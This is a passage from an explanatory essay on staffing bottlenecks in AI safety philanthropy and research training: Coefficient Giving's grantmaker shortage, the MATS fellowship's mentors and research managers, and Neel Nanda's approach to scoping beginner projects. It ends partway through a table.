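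The staff also found it hard to tell which candidates were good. They usually had no clear view of a candidate until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could form one in less than four to six weeks. Some tests borrowed from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, seemed fair but were less relevant to the job. A new test that imitated a grant investigation was more relevant, but it may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas.

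So Open Philanthropy lacked the ability to scope work and judge people more than it lacked time for weekly meetings. Another manager would have helped only if they also worked out what the analysts should do. More advertising would have helped even less, since none of the 58 best performers came through cold outreach and 90% had heard about the job from several sources in the funder's existing network. Personal encouragement did seem to matter, since Muehlhauser thought three of the five hires each had at least a 25% chance of not applying without it.

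Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, said the funder would not run so large a trial that year. He expected it to keep giving at about the same rate, well over $100 million a year, while it built up its staff. The shortage of staff was one reason, and he also wanted a clearer view of how to divide money among causes before giving much more.

### Beckstead's problem and Kulveit's answer

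Many applicants to Open Philanthropy belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its members had often heard that the movement was short of talent. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), published under a pseudonym, describes the job market as seen by a member who had trained as a doctor.

The writer, who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, applied for 20 jobs and grants in a year and got none. The application to Open Philanthropy took 22 hours and ended after a work test.

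Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had described the underlying problem in a podcast interview. He said Teach for America could use thousands of people because it trained them all for one well-understood job, teaching in American schools. Effective altruism had nothing similar for its most valued goals, apart from earning money and donating it. Beckstead didn't think the movement needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy, and wanted it to focus on making good use of the people it already had.

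Jan Kulveit quoted the interview in *What to do with people?* (2019) and proposed a "hierarchical networked structure". Somebody divides a large problem into parts, and other people take charge of the parts and divide them again until newcomers can handle the pieces. A research institute's senior staff might keep the most important questions and pass the others to affiliates or to participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. A funder might let trusted people in local groups give out grants too small for its own staff to evaluate.

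Kulveit thought the movement relied too much on prioritization, in which everybody looks for the best option. Hundreds of similar people then apply for the same analyst job, while more specialized work goes undone. He also said that six volunteers who each give a tenth of their time, plus a coordinator who gives four-tenths, do more than ten such volunteers without a coordinator. Both groups put in the equivalent of one full-time job, so any gain comes from having a coordinator who attends to the work as a whole.

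One objection is that few people can build such structures. Raemon, a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Kulveit that the lack of structure was itself the obstacle to creating more, and that organizations die when they grow too fast. Another commenter, Moses, thought there were a hundred people who needed management for each one willing to manage others. Moses offered no data, but the 2018 trial suggests the shortage of managers was real. Someone who divides up a research question has to understand it well enough to know which parts matter, and the people at Open Philanthropy who could do that were already busy.

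Kulveit answered that many newcomers were as able as the people who had built the existing organizations. He granted that some organizations might be growing about as fast as they could, but he thought the movement as a whole could grow much faster. His impression was that its members spent about ten times as much effort on selecting people for jobs as on thinking about how to organize them. If he was right, the scarcity was partly a matter of choice. Raemon's objection explains why such structures grow slowly at first, as Penrose would have agreed they do, but it doesn't show that they can't grow.

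### More money than grantmakers

Open Philanthropy kept hiring, and in October 2023 it advertised more than 20 new positions in its teams on global catastrophic risks, which cover AI and biological threats. By the time it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, its AI budget was growing very fast.

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some commitments cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, so grantees' annual spending has probably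 grown less steeply.

Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI policy team, made a quick estimate in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year among them, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

That spring Coefficient Giving advertised for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists in five teams. It said its biggest bottleneck was people, not funding, and that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. Muehlhauser, who by now led its AI governance and policy work, made the case at more length on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writing as lukeprog (2026). He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When a strong candidate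 turned down an offer, he said, the funder often hired nobody, and the money sat in an account for another year.

Muehlhauser's team funded proposals it received and renewed grants to organizations it already supported. It was also doing more active grantmaking, in which the funder identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and finds someone to run it. For example, he wanted someone to start a credible scorecard of AI companies, and he thought dozens of other projects were missing.

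Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar. An applicant has already chosen a problem, made a plan and found a team, so the grantmaker only has to judge and perhaps improve them. In active grantmaking, the funder's staff do much of that work themselves, and may approach many possible founders before one agrees. Muehlhauser's team closed an open call for proposals to make time for active grantmaking. He had also advertised, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, for recruiters whose whole job would be to help find founders.

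### The argument of May 2026

Muehlhauser's post drew a long argument about whether the shortage was real. The blogger Scott Alexander had previously asked Hazell why funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted the job. Hazell had replied that the scarce people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander thought the advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of capable people would put a lot of effort into applying before learning that the funder wanted someone more senior.

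Muehlhauser disagreed that grantmakers had to be senior. Four members of his team had joined straight from university, during graduate school or soon after it, and had moved a lot of money within 18 months. (A later commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.) But he said there were "only so many early-career folks we can hire" before the funder needed more experienced managers. Hazell agreed, and added that many bright applicants lacked other traits the job required.

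This is a plain statement of the supervision claim from the person doing the hiring. But Muehlhauser gave no numbers, such as how many juniors each manager had or how many more each could take.

#### Why good organizations still lacked money

Alexander also asked why good organizations were still short of money if funds were going unspent. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million, among them METR, Apollo Research and MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers, sometimes including Alexander, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars in grants. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it too, and that if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it.

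Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organization he liked might still have a gap:

- It wants money from other funders, so as not to depend on one.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to beat the funder's other options.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and the funder can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
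- It is waiting in the queue for a grantmaker.

Only the last two are shortages of staff. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would do little for an organization that wants a second funder, and nothing for one that falls below its funding bar. Muehlhauser's better answer to Alexander was that most of the new staff on his team would work on strategy and active grantmaking, which a temporary grantmaker can't easily do in a month. The case for hiring therefore depends on how well active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher, who sorted the possible combinations of money and applicants into four scenarios, wanted much more evidence that active grantmaking works before joining such a team.

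#### Why not hire the runner-up?

Robi Rahman asked why the funder didn't make an offer to the next candidate when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but often too few candidates met its high hiring bar. Managers' scarce time was one of several reasons for the bar. An anonymous commenter doubted that this could justify leaving millions of dollars unspent.

The commenter seems to have had a point, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a manager who moves $80 million a year through her own grants spends an eighth of her time on a new hire, and her grants fall by $10 million. If the hire is only half as productive as Muehlhauser expected and moves $15 million, the funder still gives away $5 million more than if it had left the post empty.

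The calculation changes if the hire has poor judgement, because the manager must either redo every investigation, and so gain nothing from the help, or risk letting through a harmful grant. One commenter thought that Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The risk of bad grants is therefore a better defence of a high hiring bar than the demand on managers' time. That risk is also harder for outsiders to check, and several commenters suspected that the funder simply liked being selective.

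Rahman returned in June with a simpler suggestion, to hire more managers. Coefficient Giving was trying to do so. According to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, joined in July to oversee public policy, including US AI policy. The funder was already advertising for grantmakers to help build his team. Junior posts opened under an experienced new manager, much as the supervision claim predicts. His hiring also shows that a funder can recruit some managers from outside, although people with his background are hard to find.

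Peter Slattery proposed a cheaper way to widen the supply, in which people could start by making very small grants or working part-time, and those who did well would get larger budgets. This would address the difficulty Muehlhauser described in 2019, because the funder would see candidates do the real work before committing a manager to them. Someone would still have to review their grants, but a mistake with a few thousand dollars matters much less than one with $30 million.

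#### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch tried to test the claim with arithmetic. He extrapolated from older estimates that about 1,400 people worked full-time in AI safety and assumed there were 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers for each. If a typical organization has ten staff, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organizations. That seemed a light load to him, especially since many safety workers have jobs at AI companies or in government and need no grants.

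A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who signed as "cb" thought 1,400 was too low and the ratio uninformative. Much of the work is bringing in people who aren't yet in the field and so don't appear in the count. Renewing a grant can also involve more than approving it. One of cb's colleagues had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security, and Heron had started programmes to address them.

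Abramovitch wasn't persuaded. If there was more money than good projects, he said, perhaps some grantmakers should go and run projects. Neither his ratio nor cb's reply settles the matter. The ratio measures the average load, not what one more grantmaker would add. And a person able to find founders for new organizations might also be able to found one. Buhl, a commenter who had worked on starting new projects, thought this was usually the better use of such a person, because ideas are hard to convey and the people good enough to carry them out are mostly busy with something as valuable.

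#### Over 1,500 applications

In June a rejected applicant posted Coefficient Giving's letter, which said that the funder had received more than 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. The applicant took this as proof that the bottleneck did not exist. The irritation is understandable, since Muehlhauser had said in May that the funder was extending the deadline because it had too few applications.

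With ten posts, 1,500 applications would mean 150 for each, so the funder did not lack applicants in number. That figure alone doesn't show whether hiring was limited by a shortage of managers, the ability to judge candidates or the hiring bar. According to the letter, successful candidates had stood out for their knowledge of the field, their ideas for projects to fund and their reasoning under uncertainty. Someone who already has all three needs less training, so selecting for them makes sense for a funder with little time to teach.

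Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many people it hired from the round. Ten good hires would suggest that the shortage was easing, while three from 1,500 applications would suggest that hiring was limited by the funder's bar or by how it judges people. In August it was advertising for several recruiters, and in September it was still asking experienced people to get in touch.

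### Faster and larger grants

In the May exchange, Buhl had asked why the funder didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly. Hazell replied at the end of June that funders in the field already seemed to be doing so. Oehlsen confirmed in September that Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, the funder approved an initial $10 million for it.

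Grants had also become much larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that the funder had ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026. The largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization. That was nearly as much as the funder had committed to all of AI safety in 2024.

A simple formula shows why these changes matter:

money committed = grantmakers × hours each has for investigations ÷ hours per grant × average grant

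Suppose 20 grantmakers each have 1,000 hours a year for investigations, and each grant takes 100 hours and averages $1 million. Together they make 200 grants worth $200 million. If they cut the time per grant to 60 hours and raise the average to $3 million, they make about 333 grants worth $1 billion. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows how spending could grow fivefold without new hires.

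Oehlsen nevertheless wrote that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time." Staff time can still be the main limit after spending has risen, because faster procedures make the next hire more valuable. In the example, one more grantmaker adds $10 million a year before the changes and $50 million after them. But Coefficient Giving raised its commitments about sixfold in two years, partly by changing how its staff worked, which counts against the idea that a funder has to wait for new staff before it can give much more. Oehlsen didn't report how many grantmakers Coefficient Giving had in each year, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from hiring.

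The formula also treats every dollar as equally useful. A funder can make large grants most quickly to organizations it already knows, so a small group with an unfamiliar idea may get no more attention than before. Less thorough investigations may let through worse projects, and it will take years to find out. Some of the money will also go to higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving encouraged its grantees to budget for so they could compete for top people. Goolsbee's work on government research suggests that part of an increase in funding buys the same work at a higher price.

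Larger grants also shift some of the staffing problem to grantees. A grantmaker can approve $70 million for Redwood Research in far less time than Redwood needs to hire and train the people to use it. Oehlsen wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

### The expected donations and the case for giving early

Coefficient Giving was also preparing for money from other donors, especially people who had grown rich at Anthropic. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the seven co-founders' 80% pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in a February funding round. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet.) Even 1% of the pledged money would be about $378 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI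 safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025.

David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give modestly at first because they are busy, though he expected the founders to keep their promises eventually. Much of the money may go to global health or politics. Donors with little time tend to rely on advisers, and Coefficient Giving is one of the largest. New donors could therefore give the same few dozen grantmakers more work.

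Oehlsen argued that grantees should have more money before this wave comes. Organizations need time to hire, plan and expand, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. If an organization can grow by a third each year, one extra supervisor today becomes about 1.8 in two years, compared with only one if the donor waits until then to fund the position.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, made a related argument in December 2025, which Transformer summarized. He thought his donations would matter more now because he expected his favourite charities to receive much more money later. For a charity that has $1 million this year and expects $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 is 10% of the budget now and 1% later. Kaufman's argument depends only on the usual assumption that each extra dollar does less good than the last. Oehlsen's argument requires early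 money to increase what an organization can do later, which it won't if the organization spends it on more juniors than its supervisors can train.

The early money could also do harm if the later money never comes, because an organization that has doubled its staff may have to dismiss half of them. Something similar happened to effective altruist charities in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and they lost grants they had counted on. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, so a repeat of FTX's fraud is unlikely, but its share price could still fall sharply.

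Chuzeville's scenario, in which the whole field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028, now looks low, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than that in 2026. But committing money is easier than spending it well, and commitments could exceed what the field can responsibly spend for some time. In 2019 Karnofsky held giving steady while he built up a staff. Oehlsen is increasing giving and staff at the same time, because she thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and there may be no time to do one before the other.

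## MATS: mentors and research managers in a training programme

MATS is a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving helps fund it, and its alumni work at most of the field's organizations. Ryan Kidd, who runs it with Christian Smith, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that he still considered mentorship the field's main bottleneck. Employers whom MATS interviewed largely agree, but MATS's own figures on mentors are less consistent with his claim.

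### How a fellowship works

Applicants choose among seven tracks, which range from empirical research to biosecurity. According to MATS, they currently fill in a general application and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass and want to do empirical research then take one or two assessments of research taste and programming. After that, the choice is mostly up to the mentors, who lead "streams" with their own research agendas. They interview applicants, set them work tests and rank them, and a matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' own.

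MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme. Language models screened and scored the applications, so mentors had to consider only about 600 people for about 120 places.

Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks. They receive a stipend of $19,200, money for computing, and free housing and meals. Their mentor usually proposes projects or sets the general direction, and meets them for at least an hour a week. Halfway through, fellows submit a research plan. At the end they can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding and mentorship, which about 80% of recent applicants received.

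The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS in 2021 as a trial. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor, according to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. Kidd, a physicist by training, was one of the five participants. The later figures in this table come from MATS's pages on its Summer 2022, Winter 2022–23, Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 cohorts.

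| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 trial | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Between the summers of 2022 and 2026, the number of fellows per cohort grew by about 40% a year and the number of mentors by about 94%. MATS ran three cohorts in 2026, so its yearly intake grew faster than its cohort size.

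MATS therefore grew by finding more mentors rather than by giving each mentor more fellows. Fellows don't necessarily get four times as much supervision now, because mentors often share a project and most have full-time jobs elsewhere. But the average mentor supervises far fewer people than the limit of four or five subordinates that Graicunas proposed.

### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed people in the field about whom they want to hire. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews, lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and others. They promised the interviewees anonymity and published what they took to be the consensus.

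They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, and the best develop good judgement about which experiment to run next. Connectors create new agendas by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects. Different organizations wanted different types:

| Employer or kind of work | Wanted most | Wanted next |
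|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

A small nonprofit usually forms around one connector's agenda and needs people to carry it out. Its founders can manage a handful of staff themselves. But as organizations approached 20 staff, their leaders wanted someone to manage people and projects, even if that person had no research vision. Brooks's surgeon needed support staff for a similar reason.

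yams and colleagues thought that people with these skills were common outside AI safety, and that organizations often hired them with little background in the field. Even so, too few were arriving. Kidd later suggested why in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026). He said the job takes both skill at managing people and research experience, so an employer is "trying to hit two bullseyes."

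John Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS Research in late 2025, with people at companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, suggested a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. Interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Technical employers still mostly wanted iterators, though many expected connectors to become more valuable as AI took over routine experiments.

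Hiring more amplifiers would only partly solve the problem Teichman described. They can take over planning and career advice, which frees some of a research lead's time, but they may not be able to tell a junior which experiment isn't worth running.

Both studies rely on what leaders believe about their own organizations. MATS chose whom to interview and published impressions instead of counts, and Teichman heard from fewer people in policy than in technical work. MATS also has a stake in the findings, because a shortage of supervised training is a reason to fund MATS. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up.

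### Why scarce supervision makes employers choosy

According to Teichman, employers who are short of supervisors hire only people who need little supervision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a research lead can spare six hours a week for new staff. She can hire gifted beginners, who each complete ten useful experiments a month but need three hours of direction a week, or less gifted but more independent people, who each complete seven and need one hour. She has time to supervise two of the beginners, who would complete 20 experiments a month in total, or six of the independent people, who would complete 42.

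If she has money for two posts, she should hire two gifted beginners, who will complete 20 experiments a month. If only her time is limited, she can hire six independent people, who will complete 42. So a field with enough money but too few supervisors will turn away some of its most talented beginners, even if they would have been the better researchers in a few years.

Hiring mistakes also become more serious. A beginner who needs three hours of the lead's time each week and leaves after six months has taken nearly 80 hours. Kidd said that employers had the money and the need to hire, but they asked whether each candidate was good enough to justify the extra management. They also wanted people who could soon manage others.

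That makes reliable information about candidates valuable. The people Teichman interviewed trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a strong reference from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than interviews, credentials or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors describe every student as brilliant.

A fellowship helps because a mentor watches the fellow work for three months and can then describe them to employers. Of the 123 MATS alumni who answered a 2025 survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. People who had done well were probably more likely to answer.

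Some employers told Teichman that three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close direction. Others wanted trials of four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

Relying on trusted references favours people who have already worked with somebody trusted. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that references from AI safety organizations were the strongest sign in MATS admissions that a mentor would rank an applicant. That may be because such applicants are better, or because mentors recognize the names.

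Hiring people whom somebody else has trained can also make the shortage last longer. Each employer gains by doing this, but if all of them do it, few beginners get the experience they need to become supervisors. Fellowships reduce this problem because donors pay for the training, though mentors still have to find the time.

Supervision may be less scarce at some companies than these interviews suggest. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18. He also said the Anthropic team was tripling each year. If those figures are right, teams can grow quickly with far more than four juniors per manager, but the figures don't show how much direction each person got.

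### What research managers take over

MATS has tried to get more out of its mentors by giving part of their job to research managers. Cameron, who managed fellows in London in 2025, described the work in *About my Job*. The mentor directs the research, including what to study and how to interpret the results. The research manager helps the fellow plan the project, set weekly goals, prepare for meetings with the mentor, improve drafts and apply for jobs or grants. The manager also checks how the fellow is coping and deals with computing accounts and expenses.

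Cameron met each fellow for about half an hour a week and spent about another hour per fellow on follow-up work. At that rate, a manager with six fellows would spend about nine hours a week on them, which leaves time for mentors, events and other projects. Some mentors meet their fellows for only an hour a week, so fellows may get more of their manager's time than of their mentor's.

The division isn't strict. Cameron also questioned fellows' plans and conclusions, because too much encouragement early in a project can lead to uninformative experiments. He could often do this without deep technical knowledge by asking about priorities and uncertainties. But a manager who doesn't understand the method may miss a mistake that the fellow has also missed.

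Some mentors share or limit the work in other ways. One mentor on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page expects a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student in his group to give the fellow feedback about once a week. A biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy but will not debug code.

In a MATS recruitment post, Daniel Filan, then a senior research manager, wrote that fellows estimated research management helped them get 18% more done. He said each manager had about six fellows, so a manager would add about as much output as one extra fellow (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). If mentors are scarce, the manager is the better addition, because an extra fellow would need a mentor's time. Filan thought it plausible but not obvious that the figures could be taken at face value.

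His caution seems right, because fellows can only guess how much they would have done without a manager. One former fellow wrote that his manager had more than doubled his productivity, but in the 2025 alumni survey only 13 people attributed MATS's effect on them to one-to-one support from its staff. MATS could measure the effect of managers better by giving randomly chosen fellows more of a manager's time and comparing their work with the other fellows' work.

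Even if the 18% figure is reliable, it doesn't show that mentors can take on more fellows. The number of fellows per mentor has fallen since MATS introduced a team to coach fellows in winter 2022–23. The fall may be due to how MATS assigns fellows, so research managers may still save mentors' time, but MATS's growth is not evidence that they do.

At six fellows per research manager, a cohort of 120 needs 20 research managers. Each senior manager leads three or four research managers, so the cohort also needs five to seven senior managers. MATS can recruit research managers from a wider pool than mentors, since a research manager doesn't need a research agenda. Kidd said that most research managers at MATS had some academic or research experience, and that others had worked in consulting or at technology start-ups.

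A 2026 proposal would also have fellowships hire researchers without permanent jobs to work as research managers for about three months. Each manager would look after five groups, each with one mentor and three or four fellows. That is 15 to 20 fellows, about three times as many as a MATS research manager has, so each fellow would probably get less help.

The researchers would see how five mentors work, which would take more than a year if they joined one project after another. That could prepare some of them to lead teams, and so increase the number of future supervisors. However, they would make little progress on their own research, and the fellowship would have to train new managers for every cohort.

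### Are mentors scarce?

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) reported that applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from would-be fellows by 1.8, while the number of working researchers grew by only 1.25. After three years at those rates, there would be about 11 times as many mentor applications and six times as many fellow applications, but only twice as many working researchers. Kidd took this as a reason to encourage people to found more organizations and training programmes.

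The comparison is imperfect because, as Kidd explained to The Cognitive Revolution, the 1.25 is an estimate for the whole field, whereas the application figures are for MATS alone. A programme can attract more applications by becoming better known, even if the number of capable mentors stays the same. Kidd also gave lower growth rates in that interview, of about 1.5 times a year for mentors and 1.4 to 1.7 times for fellows, but applications still grew faster than the field on either set of figures.

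MATS now rejects most people who apply to mentor, which suggests that mentors are not the scarce input, provided that many of those rejected are suitable. It accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor for summer 2026 and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. That would leave about 55 mentors, but MATS later listed 100, perhaps because teams such as Anthropic's bring in several mentors together. Even 100 would be only 36% of the applicants.

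About 30 senior people reviewed the 275 applications. On their advice, MATS accepted roughly the top tenth and rejected the bottom 40%. Its staff then chose among the rest, using past ratings for returning mentors and looking for new mentors who would cover neglected subjects.

MATS has reason to set a high standard for mentors, because unsuitable ones can waste fellows' time or teach them poor research habits. But it had more mentors who met that standard than it used. Kidd said that at least 100 and perhaps 150 of the people it turned away were above the standard, and he had passed their names to other programmes for two or three years. It isn't clear whether he meant the number in one round or over several.

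The standard also depends partly on how large a cohort MATS wants. In an earlier account of how it chose mentors, MATS said it set its cut-offs at five and seven out of ten partly to get highly rated mentors and partly to reach its target of 80 fellows. It also used the ratings to decide how many fellows to offer each mentor, although some mentors took fewer.

So a shortage of mentors doesn't seem to limit the size of MATS. The limit could instead be money, office space or staff. Another 100 fellows would cost $1.92 million in stipends alone and require 16 or 17 more research managers.

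Employers could still be right that they lack supervisors, because mentoring a fellow takes less commitment than managing an employee. MATS finds the fellow, pays the stipend and provides a research manager. The mentor spends perhaps an hour a week for three months, gets help with a project, and can see whether the fellow is worth hiring. A mentor might gladly do this but have no time to manage another employee for several years.

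Even so, most fellows find work in the field. MATS reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and its website now lists 75% for those who finished before 2026. The figure may have dropped only because the newest alumni have had less time to find jobs. Some fellows would have entered the field without the programme. According to MATS, about half of the fellows in an earlier cohort said they might otherwise have done independent research that summer.

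Which mentors count as good also depends on who judges them. One critic, Jeremy, thought MATS had dropped mentors who worked on the central problems of alignment in favour of people working on easier but useless problems. Kidd replied that Jeremy was talking about two people whose research Kidd also thought important, and that the committee of experts had informed the decision. Jeremy called MATS the best-run organization he had encountered, but didn't think deferring to a committee was a good excuse. If the committee undervalues some kind of research, MATS will have too few mentors for it however many apply.

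### Has growth lowered the quality of fellows?

Some people would prefer the field to grow slowly even if it had enough supervisors. A memo circulated in 2022 argued that recruiting large numbers of people would dilute the field's quality. Kidd disagrees. He thinks fellowships and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that a larger field would do more good in total even if the average researcher were worse.

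Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, replied that the people a programme tries to keep out don't go away. He said they feel they deserve the field's money and jobs, and some learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, which makes every signal of talent less reliable. He also thought it obvious that the median MATS fellow had got worse over several cohorts, and said half of recent fellows could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was false in his experience.

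Kidd pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. Habryka answered that his theory predicts this fall, because a programme that attracts more people trying to game it will have a lower acceptance rate. Kidd accepted that the rate was not meant as proof on its own. A low rate reflects high demand for places and doesn't measure the quality of the people admitted.

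Scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, have also risen, according to Kidd, but MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* casts doubt on whether higher scores mean better fellows. In three recent cohorts, an applicant who was admitted had outscored one who wasn't about 70 to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, most of whom had probably scored well, and a test usually predicts less within such a narrow group. So the test may still be useful for rejecting weak programmers.

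Mentors' ratings of their fellows are more relevant. Kidd said that these had risen consistently, but the average stayed between 6.98 and 7.10 out of ten in the three cohorts that MATS analysed, so any large rise must have come earlier. Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the question changed. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors how strongly they wanted a fellow to get support to continue, and the average was 8.1. MATS also quoted a commenter named Vaniver, who suggested that people often give a seven or an eight when they mean "neutral".

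The mentors have changed too. Habryka suspected that ratings rose because MATS had added mentors who mainly wanted skill in machine learning. Kidd thought this was basically correct and a good thing. Mentors rate fellows separately on research execution, subject skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* explains that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together. They are therefore a poor way to test Habryka's view, which is roughly that fellows have become better engineers but care less about the risks.

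Kidd's remaining evidence is that MATS places its fellows well. This shows that employers want them, but AI companies are expanding quickly and have the most money to hire machine learning researchers. Placements could therefore rise even if fellows' understanding of AI risk got worse. Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni worked at the leading companies on making AI more capable, so few seem to have used MATS as a route into that work.

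One person who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts guessed that the quality of participants had fallen slightly. He thought the earlier cohort had more people who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. A MATS staff member thought it plausible that between one and five fellows account for most of a cohort's impact. If so, MATS could raise its average by rejecting weak applicants and still lose much of its value by missing a few unusual ones.

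Kidd and Habryka could also both be partly right. If a cohort of 30 has three outstanding people and a cohort of 100 has six, their number has doubled while their share has fallen from 10% to 6%. Kidd thought something similar had happened with connectors, whose number had generally grown while their share fell.

They also disagree about what makes a good fellow. Habryka wants people who care deeply about the risks and can judge which research matters. Kidd is content for most mentors to care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, and he thinks it good that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. He said that many of the mentors Habryka rates highly think strategy can be learned on the job. Habryka agreed that it often can be, but he was still pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care about the risks. Another mentor cared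 less about whether fellows were concerned about the risks than about whether they wanted to understand how intelligence works. He thought most projects at a recent MATS poster session were shallow, partly because fellows' careers benefit most from projects that are easy to show to others.

If Habryka is right about gaming, extra applicants add to the work of experienced people even when the number of places stays the same. Test scores and polished applications become less informative, so employers rely more on the judgement of someone who has worked with the candidate. They mostly trust the judgement of senior researchers who are already short of time to supervise.

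## Neel Nanda's mentoring: scoping research projects for newcomers

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their answers, often by examining the calculations inside them. According to MATS, he has worked with about 60 of its fellows. He usually takes on eight at a time, whereas the average mentor in summer 2026 had 1.2. He can supervise so many partly because he selects people who need little help, and partly because he has thought hard about how to make a project small enough for a beginner.

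Nanda is an example of how quickly people can become supervisors in a young field. When the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2025, he was 26, had no doctorate and had worked on interpretability for about four years. He had already mentored about 50 people. He attributed his success mostly to luck, but he also said he enjoys supervising, which many researchers do only grudgingly.

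### A list of 200 problems

In December 2022 Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for people who wanted to start doing research but didn't know what to work on. Each post explained why one area mattered, gave advice and listed problems, which he graded by difficulty:

| Grade | Kind of problem | Nanda's guess at the time needed |
|---|---|---|
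| A | Good for a beginner | A few days to two weeks, after some study |
| B | Possible for a beginner, but a substantial project | At least several weeks |
| C | Harder or less clear, and not advisable as a first project | Often two to three months for an intern |
| D | Exciting and ambitious, but only a rough idea | No estimate, because someone has to scope it first |

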